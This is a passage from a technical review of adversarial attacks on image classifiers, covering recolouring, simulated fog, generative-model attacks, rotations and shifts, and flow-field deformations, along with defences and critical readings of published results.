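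The attack picks random shifts within these ranges and needs only the predicted class. It scales the first shifts down and allows larger ones as the trials go on. Shamsabadi and colleagues built examples on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then tried them on two other networks. The figures are success rates:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
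| DeepFool | 98.3% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |

Colour changes transferred from ResNet-50 to AlexNet much better than these early pixel attacks did, partly because AlexNet is a weak classifier that labelled only 51.7% of clean images correctly. When ColorFool images were made using AlexNet and tested on ResNet-50, the attack succeeded only 11.4% of the time.

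Recolouring also survives filters that remove pixel noise, because it changes large areas evenly. For a ResNet-50 scene classifier, a detector based on rounding, blurring and JPEG compression caught 95% of adversarial examples made with the basic iterative method but only 25% of those made with ColorFool. ColorFool also succeeded on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images against a network that used adversarial training and a modified loss.

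The evidence that the results look natural is weaker. Shamsabadi and colleagues used NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a photograph. On ImageNet, ColorFool's images for ResNet-50 scored 5.24 on average and the originals 5.23. But a version of the attack without limits for sky, skin or grass also scored 5.24, even though Shamsabadi and colleagues call its colours unrealistic. The score evidently doesn't reflect the problem that the limits are meant to solve.

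### Simulated fog

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, added fog across aerial photographs to fool classifiers that recognise types of land use, such as harbours, runways and forests. Their attack, FogFool, starts with Perlin noise, a standard way to draw clouds and smoke in computer graphics. This method places random arrows on the corners of a grid and blends their influence smoothly across each square. FogFool adds together six layers of this noise, each with twice the detail and half the strength of the one before.

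The result is a mask C. FogFool whitens it slightly and mixes it with the photograph x:

F = 0.8C + 0.2

x′ = 0.6F + 0.4x

Only 40% of the original contrast remains. The attack then adjusts the mask over 20 steps. Each step moves every mask value by 1/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign, with momentum, then blurs the mask slightly to keep the fog smooth.

Zhuang and colleagues tested eight convolutional networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, on two collections of aerial images. UC Merced has 21 classes, and NWPU-RESISC45 has 44 after they removed the class "cloud". These are the average success rates:

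| Test | UC Merced | NWPU-RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|
| FogFool, untargeted | 96.8% | 99.96% |
| Projected gradient descent, untargeted | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| FogFool, targeted | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| FogFool, transfer to five other networks | 51.6% | 83.7% |
| Best of seven other attacks, same transfer test | 50.6% | 76.3% |

Fog alone seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Unoptimised fog of the same density left most networks with over 90% of their normal accuracy. The mask has a separate value for every pixel and colour channel. Ignoring the blur, 20 steps can change the mask by 20/255 and the final image by 0.48 times as much, or nearly 10 brightness levels. FogFool is therefore close to an ordinary pixel attack on a foggy picture, and no one could arrange real fog over a city to match its mask.

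FogFool's advantage in transfer also depends heavily on AlexNet, an old network. Without it, FogFool's average is about 3 points above the best rival's on NWPU-RESISC45 and 5 points below it on UC Merced. Zhuang and colleagues set no norm limit on the fog, so the comparison doesn't control for the size of the change.

### Searching inside a generative model

All these attacks start from a photograph. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, instead created new images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a second network trained to tell these images from real ones. Their generator takes a class y and a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, and produces an image g(z, y) of that class. Changing z might make a digit thicker or more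 slanted.

To make a 3 that the classifier f reads as an 8, the attacker fixes y at 3 and searches for a suitable z by minimising L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

L₀ = −log f(8 | g(z, 3))

L₁ = the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(3 | g(z, 3))

L₀ makes the classifier predict 8. L₁ keeps z near a random starting point z⁰, because otherwise every search might end at the same image. L₂ uses a second classifier c, trained along with the generator, to keep the image looking like a 3.

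Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which provide a proof that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 cannot fool the classifier on most digits. The proofs limited the success rates of such pixel attacks to 35.0% and 5.8%, but their attack reached 86.6% and 88.8%. The proofs still hold because they cover only images close to a given digit. Against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the attack succeeded 85.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the best published pixel attack.

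*Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) searched a GAN's latent code to produce training images with new lighting or hairstyles.

Recent attacks mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step and can then generate an image from pure noise. In *ScoreAdv* (2025), the attacker shifts the image slightly after each step, following the classifier's gradient towards the target class. The model's next step tends to remove anything that looks unnatural.

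A strong nudge can distort the main object. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* by adding a second, less prominent object, called a carrier, to the background. Their attack scales the gradient to a fixed overall size at each step, so a larger gradient in one part of the picture leaves a smaller share for the others. Suppose the gradient has length 3 on the main object and 4 on the background. The total length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the main object receives 3/5 of the fixed size. If a carrier adds a gradient of length 12, the total becomes √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 and the main object receives only 3/13. This assumes that adding the carrier doesn't change the other two gradients, and a smaller share doesn't guarantee that the main object stays undistorted.

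### Does the image still show the same class?

A generator sometimes produces an image of the wrong class, and an attack that searches for images the classifier doesn't assign to the intended class will find those failures. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images meant to show the digit 3, but 20 of them look like 8s. If the classifier correctly labels those 20 as 8s and mislabels 10 of the genuine 3s, an attacker who collects every image not classified as a 3 gets 30 supposed adversarial examples, 20 of which are the generator's mistakes. Hosseini and Poovendran raised this objection to an earlier GAN-based attack, whose images looked natural but could belong to a different class from the original.

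Song and colleagues used human labels to check what each generated image showed. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled each image, and the majority label was used. Workers could answer "N/A" if an image showed no digit. On real MNIST digits, the majority label was correct 99.6% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if the majority label matched the intended class, so the success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% exclude images in which the generator failed to produce that class.

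The averages combine very different results for different digits. In the images made to fool the two certified classifiers, people recognised about 96% of the intended 8s but only 48.3% and 57.3% of the intended 1s. The generator had therefore failed to produce a recognisable 1 in roughly half of the supposed adversarial examples for that digit. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces partly because people find them easy to label. The same check would be harder with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

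In one version of the attack by Jiang and colleagues, the carrier belongs to the target class, so the target label isn't clearly wrong. For example, someone might add a small teapot beside a dog, and the classifier might label the image "teapot". Jiang and colleagues found that people still saw the original subject as the main content, but a classifier that can give only one label can't name both objects.

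Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, rule out such cases by requiring the original image to have exactly one correct label. They also require that people rate the altered image about as real as an unaltered one. To test six attacks against this standard, they asked 346 people to rate photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person saw 50 real images and 50 altered by one of the attacks. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

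| Attack | How it changes the image | Success rate | Rating, altered | Rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours with a colourisation network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Gives each region a colour typical of such regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
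| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues had allowed a difference of 0.2 points, but the smallest they found was 1.1. The most successful attack was also the most conspicuous, and the least conspicuous one rarely worked. An attack may need cruder changes to fool an adversarially trained network than an ordinary one, so the images might look better if the target were an ordinary network. The hue and saturation shift succeeded far less often here than it had on CIFAR-10, perhaps because Fazlija and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified correctly with high confidence.

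These ratings show only that people notice the changes, which doesn't mean they misidentify the object. A lizard with red patches looks edited but is still a lizard, and many attackers don't need to hide the editing. It is less clear that people would still recognise the object in ACA's images, because ACA produces an entirely new picture that only vaguely resembles the original and often shows the main object abstractly. To find out, someone would have to repeat Song and colleagues' labelling test on these images.

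Software can't yet replace the human raters. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures of image quality, NCF scored best of the six attacks, although people had found its images the most obviously altered.

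## Rotating and shifting the image

An attacker can fool a classifier by rotating an image or shifting it a few pixels. The attacker chooses only the angle and the horizontal and vertical distances, not new colours. These changes also happen by accident when someone holds a camera at a slight angle, so they matter even without an attacker.

### The smallest transformation that works

In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) looked for the smallest combination of rotation, shift and scaling that changes a classifier's prediction. They needed a single measure of size for all three. The Euclidean distance between the original and transformed images doesn't work well, because it can stay the same when the shift gets larger. If a black image has one white pixel, shifting the image by one pixel changes two values by 1, which gives a distance of √2. Shifting it by ten pixels gives the same distance.

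Fawzi and Frossard instead followed the image as it moves. All the rotated, shifted and rescaled versions of an image form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of possible images. The geodesic distance between two versions is the length of the shortest path along this surface. In the example, if only shifts are possible, each pixel of movement adds 1.41 to the path, so a shift of ten pixels has length 14.1. The invariance score of a classifier on an image x is

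the smallest d(x, x′) / ‖x‖₂ for which F(x′) ≠ F(x)

where x′ is a transformed version of x and d is the geodesic distance. A higher score means a more robust classifier.

The Manitest algorithm searches a grid of possible transformations, with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. It starts from the unaltered image, visits the grid points in order of distance, and stops at the first one that changes the prediction. On MNIST, a small convolutional network scored 1.5. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier with no built-in tolerance for movement, scored 1.1. But adding transformed digits to its training data raised its score by about half, above the convolutional network's.

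Invariance scores were much lower on CIFAR-10. For an image with an average score, the version that fooled a three-layer network looked almost identical to the original. Adding the third layer lowered the network's error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased its invariance score, so accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to this kind of robustness.

### Following the gradient along the surface

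Manitest slows down quickly as the number of parameters grows. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with a gradient method called ManiFool. Like DeepFool, it moves step by step towards a class boundary. An ordinary gradient step would change each pixel independently and leave the surface of transformed images, so ManiFool looks for the change in parameters that comes closest to having the same effect:

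u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ∇g

Here g is the current class's score minus another class's score, and each column of the matrix J is the rate at which the pixels change with one parameter. ManiFool applies the transformation described by u and repeats the calculation from the new image until the prediction changes. It does this for several other classes and keeps the smallest transformation.

Jᵀ∇g is the ordinary gradient from the chain rule, and the factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects for rotation and shift having different units. Suppose g falls by 6 per unit of rotation and by 2 per unit of shift, but a unit of rotation moves the image a distance of 3 and a unit of shift moves it only 1. Both then reduce g by 2 per unit of distance, yet a plain gradient step would use 6 units of rotation for every 2 of shift. If the two effects on the image are at right angles, ManiFool divides by the squared distances, 9 and 1,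 which gives steps of 0.67 units of rotation and 2 of shift. Each moves the image a distance of 2.

Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST digits. A lower score is better because it means the method found a smaller transformation.

| Transformations allowed | Manitest: score, time per image | ManiFool: score, time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1.54, 2.7 s | 1.68, 2.6 s |
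| Rotation and shift | 1.33, 23.9 s | 1.40, 3.6 s |
| Scaling and shift | 1.32, 34.6 s | 1.41, 6.2 s |
| All three | 1.25, 29.5 s | 1.26, 3.1 s |

ManiFool was fast enough to use on ImageNet classifiers. In one example, a barely visible transformation made AlexNet label a sorrel horse as a basset hound. Within a family of networks, such as the ResNets, deeper versions were more robust, but the 16-layer VGG network was more robust than the 18-layer ResNet.

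Kanbak and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network for one more pass on ManiFool's images, which raised its score from 1.13 to 1.78. Training on random transformations of similar size instead raised it to 1.55, and training on ordinary images left it at 1.10. Since ManiFool also computed these scores, part of the gain could be because the network had become harder for ManiFool in particular to fool. But the network also made far fewer errors on random transformations, which don't depend on ManiFool. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.6 points.

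### Three ways to choose the angle and the shift

A geodesic score is hard to picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, set the budget in degrees and pixels instead. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), a rotation by θ and a shift by (δu, δv) move the point (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

and the attacker looks for the θ, δu and δv that maximise the loss.

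Take the pixel at (10, 0), with a rotation of 30° and a shift of (3, 0). The rotation moves it to (8.66, 5.00) and the shift to (11.66, 5.00), which lies between two pixels. Software handles such positions with bilinear interpolation, which blends the four surrounding pixels according to how close they are. At (11.66, 5.00), the pixel at (11, 5) gets a weight of 0.34 and the one at (12, 5) gets 0.66. The other two get zero because the vertical position is a whole number. If the two values are 0.2 and 0.8, the result is 0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.596. At (11.66, 5.25), all four pixels would count, with weights of 0.255 and 0.495 in row 5 and 0.085 and 0.165 in row 6. (Programs usually work backwards, finding the point in the old image that supplies each pixel of the new one, but they blend the values in the same way.)

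Interpolation also makes the image differentiable, which a first-order attack needs. In the example, moving the sampling point 0.1 pixels to the right raises the value by 0.06, so the slope is 0.6 per pixel.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They compared three attacks:

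- **The first-order attack** starts from random parameters and follows the gradient for 200 steps. Each step is 1% of the parameter's range, so the attack can cross the whole range if the gradient leads that way.
- **Grid search** tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations. The angles are 2° apart.
- **Worst-of-10** tries ten random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss.

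Grid search and worst-of-10 need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work as black-box attacks. These are the accuracies of networks with standard training:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| First-order | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

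A 30° tilt is easy to notice, but people can still recognise the objects. Combining shifts and rotations reduces accuracy far more than using either alone. On MNIST, grid search reduced accuracy to 89.8% with shifts, 71.0% with rotations and 26.0% with both together. Many digits were therefore classified correctly under every individual shift and rotation on the grid, but misclassified under some combination of the two.

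### Why the gradient does so badly

Following the gradient is usually the best way to find adversarial pixel changes, but on all three datasets it was worse than ten random guesses at finding adversarial rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random transformation, which is where the attack starts.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for individual images and found many local maxima, most of them low. If the loss has a peak of 1 at 5° and a peak of 4 at −20°, with a dip between them, an attacker who climbs from 8° stops at 5° and misses the higher peak. The angles that fool a classifier also tend to lie in several separate ranges, with correct predictions in between. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the attack had no slope to follow.

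Mądry and colleagues had also found many local maxima for pixel changes, but those all had similar losses, so it made little difference which one an attack reached. The number of parameters may explain the difference. An attacker who can adjust thousands of pixel values can nearly always find some direction in which the loss still rises, while one who can adjust only the angle and two shifts has few ways around a dip in the loss. Interpolation probably adds to the problem, because the slope at each point depends only on the nearest pixels and changes as soon as the point moves past one of them.

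This casts some doubt on ManiFool, which also follows gradients. Engstrom and colleagues point out that nobody knows how close its transformations are to the smallest possible ones. ManiFool's transformations were within 10% of Manitest's on MNIST. But Kanbak and colleagues made no such comparison on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where the loss has more peaks.

Grid search can miss a combination that lies between its grid points, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the table shows.

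### Does cropping cause the errors?

Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame and leaves empty areas, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. The classifier might fail simply because part of the object is missing from the image.

To test whether missing content caused the errors, they placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that no part of it was lost, and trained new networks on these padded images. Grid search reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. The ImageNet accuracy is lower than the 31.4% with cropping, so missing content can't be the main cause.

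They also tried filling the corners of CIFAR-10 images with a mirror image instead of black. Accuracy under grid search was 5.4%, so the black corners weren't responsible for the low accuracy either. The filling did matter for networks trained on transformed images. A network trained only with black corners scored 59.9% under grid search with black corners but 40.6% with mirrored ones. Training with both mostly closed this gap, with scores of 57.0% for black corners and 52.6% for mirrored ones.

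### Training and voting

The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues also adapted adversarial training. Since the gradient is unreliable and a full grid search would take far too long, they generated ten random versions of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This method, called worst-of-10, made training about six times slower.

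Another defence needs no retraining. The classifier labels several copies of the image it receives, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and outputs the most common label. Voting can help because most rotations and shifts of an image don't cause the classifier to mislabel it, and the attacker doesn't control the ones the defence adds.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary images, then under grid search, then under grid search with voting.

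| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6%, 2.8%, 7.9% | 76.0%, 31.4%, 40.2% |
| Random transformations | 90.0%, 58.9%, 69.7% | 66.0%, 32.9%, 44.5% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3%, 69.2%, 77.3% | 76.1%, 52.8%, 56.5% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 91.0%, 71.2%, 81.5% | 74.6%, 50.2%, 56.2% |

In the last row, the training used rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to about 13% of the image size, both beyond the attacker's limits. On MNIST, combining this training with voting raised accuracy under grid search to 98.5%.

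Random transformations helped a great deal on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet, where they also lowered accuracy on clean images by ten points. Worst-of-10 training gained 21 points on ImageNet without that loss, whereas adversarial training against pixel changes usually lowers clean accuracy by several points. The best ImageNet network still failed on more than 40% of images under attack. Voting does not always help either, and on the standard MNIST network it lowered accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 18.8%.

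### One-pixel shifts in newer classifiers

Much smaller movements can also change a prediction. Azulay and Weiss reported in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) that making the same imperceptible change to every image could fool the convolutional networks of the time in 30% of cases. People had often assumed that these networks would tolerate shifts because convolution applies the same filters everywhere in an image.

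Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether newer models had overcome the problem. They cut a crop of 224 by 224 pixels from a slightly larger photograph, then moved the crop. One edge of the picture disappears and a new strip appears on the other side, as when someone turns a camera slightly. The attacker picks the most damaging shift. These are the shares of 1,000 ImageNet images whose predicted label changed:

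| Classifier | Shift size 1 pixel | Shift size 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC, built to tolerate shifts | 2.7% | 12.3% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 1.3% | 10.1% |

The best newer models are roughly twice as stable as ResNet-50, but OpenCLIP is no more stable than ResNet-50, even though it was trained on about two billion images. AFC guarantees the same output for cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. Real camera movements aren't cyclic, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

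Shifman and Weiss's own defence, crop selection, scores every smaller crop of the image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. A shifted image still contains nearly all the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest and the classifier receives the same input. The formula can be a random filter, as long as it stays the same for every image. The defence lowered DINOv2's accuracy by about 1.5 points.

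Shifman and Weiss also looked at the embeddings that the models compute before choosing a label. For 38% of images, a one-pixel shift changed which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class had the closest DINOv2 embedding. This is a strict test, since several of those pictures may be almost equally close.

### Vision transformers and rotation

The operation a vision transformer uses to compare image patches doesn't depend on their positions, so developers usually add a position encoding to each patch, a list of numbers representing its location. Rotating the image moves its contents to patches with different encodings.

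In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) trained pairs of small transformers on upright images only, then tested them on rotated ones to see how much the positional encoding matters. One transformer in each pair learned a separate encoding for every position, while the other calculated its encodings from the similarities between patches.

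| Test images | Learned encoding | Similarity encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Printed digits, 15° | 66.3% | 86.2% |
| Printed digits, 45° | 12.0% | 31.5% |
| Clothing, 15° | 58.2% | 64.6% |
| Clothing, 30° | 32.8% | 23.8% |

The similarity encoding did better at small angles, but on clothing it was the worse of the two by 30°. Both transformers deteriorated badly, which is unsurprising for four-layer networks trained without rotated images. Large pretrained models seem less affected. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features that CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP compute for an image before and after rotation. The features became less similar at larger angles but stayed very similar up to about 30°, although that doesn't guarantee that the rotated image would get the same label.

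### Networks built to handle rotation

Some networks are designed to give the same prediction when an image is rotated by certain angles. Their internal features are equivariant to rotation, meaning that rotating the input rotates the features in a matching way. Averaging over the orientations at the end then removes the effect of the rotation.

*REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) builds a transformer of this kind. Its first layer applies every filter in several orientations, for example four, 90° apart. Later layers compare patches across positions and orientations, and convolutions replace the position encoding. Rotating the image by 90° therefore only rearranges the features.

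In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) did the same for Mamba, a newer type of network that reads an image's patches along a fixed path. Rotating the image changes the order in which its patches are read, so they used four reading paths that turn into one another when the image rotates by 90°. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, their network scored 88.6% on upright images, compared with 87.8% for the original design, and needed a third as many parameters.

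This guarantee covers rotations of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. It doesn't cover Engstrom and colleagues' attack, which is limited to 30° and so can't reach any of these angles except 0°. Zhao and colleagues also tested every multiple of 15°, and their network was more accurate than the original at angles between the multiples of 90°. A competing design that also did well at multiples of 90° was much less accurate between them.

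Equivariance is most useful for images with no natural upright position. *Equi-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer whose accuracy on microscope images of tissue stayed consistent across rotation angles. Everyday scenes usually have the sky at the top and the road at the bottom, which a network can use. Zhao and colleagues used their networks to label each region of an image and found much larger gains on aerial and medical images than on ordinary photographs, where the results were mixed.

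Most of these newer experiments measure accuracy at fixed angles, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a classifier gets every image right at 90% of angles, but the angles at which it fails differ from image to image. Its accuracy at any fixed angle would be about 90%, but an attacker who can try every angle would always succeed. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, accuracy was 58 points lower under the worst transformation on the grid than under a random one. Researchers would have to run the same kind of search on the new designs to find out how robust they are.

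### Turning the picture upright first

A system can also try to undo the rotation before classifying the image. In *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to estimate the rotation, scale and shift of each image from a transformer's patch features. The system reverses the estimated transformation and passes the corrected image to the classifier. Limits on each estimate prevent the system from, for example, shrinking the object until it disappears. The method improved accuracy on transformed images of insects and on medical scans.

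*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents FoCAL, a method that needs no extra training. FoCAL generates several rotated versions of the image, uses CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion to score how closely each resembles a typical photograph, and passes only the best match to the classifier. In tests with rotations in steps of 45°, FoCAL matched or beat methods trained specifically for the task, and on ImageNet it was up to 11 points better.

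Steps of 45° are too coarse to stop the attacks described here. If an attacker tilts a picture by 20°, the closest of the eight candidates to upright are tilted by 20° and −25°, so the classifier still receives an image tilted by at least 20°. FoCAL can search more finely, but it has to score every candidate with two large models, and Singhal and colleagues list this computation as one of its main limitations. They suggest running the full search only when a picture does not seem upright. In a preliminary test, a quick comparison with versions turned by 90° either way distinguished upright images from rotated ones 95% of the time.

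## Bending the image with a smooth displacement

A flow field gives each pixel its own displacement, whereas rotating and shifting an image moves every pixel according to the same three numbers, an angle and two offsets. An attacker can therefore use a flow field to widen one part of an object, narrow another and leave the background unchanged.

An attacker who can move each pixel independently can also scramble the picture. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, with an edge in the middle. If the second pixel takes its value from its right-hand neighbour and the third from its left-hand neighbour, the row becomes 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8. No value has moved further than one pixel, but the edge has turned into noise. If all four pixels take their values from the right, the edge moves one pixel to the left. The largest displacement is the same in both cases, so limiting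 it isn't enough to prevent scrambling, and neighbouring pixels also have to move together.

### stAdv: a penalty on uneven movement

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack called stAdv that penalises uneven movement. For each pixel (u, v) of the new image, the flow field gives a displacement (Δu, Δv) to the point in the old image that supplies its value. That point usually lies between pixels, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation:

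x′(u, v) = Σ x(q) · (1 − |u + Δu − u_q|) · (1 − |v + Δv − v_q|)

The sum runs over the four pixels q around the point, and (u_q, v_q) is the position of q. The attacker then looks for the flow field that minimises

L_adv + λ · L_flow

L_adv is Carlini and Wagner's loss on the logits with κ = 0. L_flow adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels p and q:

L_flow = Σ √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

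This quantity is called total variation. Xiao and colleagues set its weight λ to 0.05 in all their experiments and solved the problem with L-BFGS, the algorithm that Szegedy and colleagues had used for pixel changes.

Suppose one pixel has a displacement of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, while its four neighbours stay still. The sum includes each pair of neighbours twice, once from each side, so the penalty is 8 × 0.5 = 4, or 0.2 after weighting. Moving 100 scattered pixels this way gives a weighted penalty of 20. Moving a 10 by 10 block of pixels together gives only 2, because displacements differ only across the 40 pairs at the block's border. Shifting the whole image by any distance gives a penalty of zero.

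With full access to the classifier, stAdv almost always made it predict the chosen wrong class. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.56% against a ResNet-32 and 98.84% against a wide ResNet-34. On MNIST it was at least 99.95% against three small networks.

The largest displacements were usually near the edges of objects. In one ImageNet example, Xiao and colleagues made a classifier label a photograph of a mountain bike as a goldfish, a Maltese dog or a tabby cat. Nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike, although the picture also contained other objects.

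### Could people tell?

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of photographs, an original and its altered version. Participants saw each pair for two seconds, then chose the more realistic image. Over 2,740 judgements on 600 altered images, they chose the altered one 47.01% of the time (±1.96 points). If the two had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been about 50%, just outside that margin, so people seem to have noticed something, but not often. They would produce the same result by spotting the altered image in 6% of trials and guessing in the rest.

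This is much better than the ratings people gave recoloured and generated images in the study by Fazlija and colleagues. However, the two tests aren't directly comparable, partly because Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier.

The participants judged whether the images looked realistic, but they did not name the object shown. That matters little for a slightly bent photograph of a bike. It matters more for handwritten digits, which the study did not include, because bending can turn one digit into another.

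### ADef: the smallest displacement that works

In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) looked for the smallest deformation that changes the prediction. They defined the size of a flow field as the length of its longest displacement vector, so a field of size 2 moves no pixel further than 2 pixels. Their algorithm adapts DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary.

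Let f be another class's score minus the correct class's score, which is negative as long as the classifier is right. For a small flow field d, the new gap is approximately

f + Σ Dᵢ · dᵢ

where Dᵢ contains the two rates at which the gap changes as pixel i's sampling point moves horizontally and vertically. The attacker wants this sum to be zero. Many flow fields would achieve that, and ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements, known as the least-squares solution:

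dᵢ = −f · Dᵢ / Σ ‖Dⱼ‖²

Suppose the gap is −2 and only one pixel matters, with D = (1, 3). The squared length of D is 1 + 9 = 10, so the displacement is 2/10 × (1, 3) = (0.2, 0.6). It changes the gap by 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2, bringing it to 0.

The movement concentrates at edges because D is, by the chain rule, the classifier's gradient at a pixel multiplied by the slope of the image there. If the classifier's gradient is 5 both in clear sky and on the outline of a roof, and the image's horizontal slope is 0 in the sky and 0.6 at the roof, the horizontal part of D is 0 in the sky and 3 at the roof. Moving a sampling point within a uniform area doesn't change the picture, so ADef leaves such areas almost still.

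This solution can still be jagged, so ADef smooths it with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. It applies the filter S to D once to get α = S(D), then a second time to get the displacement:

d = −f · S(α) / Σ ‖αⱼ‖²

Filtering twice and dividing by the new sum keeps the predicted change in the gap the same. For example, a row of five pixels that can move only sideways might have derivatives 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 and a gap of −2. Without smoothing, the middle pixel moves by 0.5 and the others stay still. A filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ gives α = (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), and the displacements become 0.08, 0.33, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.08. The middle pixel still moves by 0.5, which closes the gap, but its neighbours now move with it.

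The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute a smoothed flow field for each candidate wrong class.
2. Keep the field with the shortest maximum displacement, and deform the image with it.
3. Repeat from the deformed image until the prediction changes. If the image ends up exactly on a boundary, enlarge the total displacement by 10% or 20%.

Alaifari and colleagues considered every wrong class on MNIST but only the second most likely class on ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the prediction without moving any pixel more than 3 pixels. The averages below cover successful attacks on correctly classified images.

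| Classifier and data | Success rate | Longest displacement | Largest change in a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, MNIST | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels | 0.75 |
| Network B, MNIST | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels | 0.77 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 0.20 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels | 0.19 |

ADef usually needed between four and seven steps. On ImageNet, moving pixels by just over half a pixel changed some pixel values by about 0.2, six times the common limit of 8/255.

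The 3-pixel limit is much looser for digits than for photographs. It is more than a tenth of the width of an MNIST image, but only 1% of the width of the 299-pixel images that Inception v3 receives. Some of the deformed digits also began to resemble the target class. In one, the top of a 4 curved inwards like that of a 9.

Smoother deformations were harder to find. Against Inception v3, Alaifari and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.12% with no smoothing, 95.91% with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 2 pixels, and 67.54% when it was 8 pixels. Part of this drop comes from the 3-pixel limit on displacement, because smoother fields have to move pixels further. A gentle bend of 4 pixels counts as a failure even though it can be hard to see in a photograph.

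### Adversarially trained networks

Xiao and colleagues also tested stAdv on networks with three kinds of adversarial training, all of which used pixel changes. Its success rate ranged from 28% to 50%. These are the results for networks trained with projected gradient descent:

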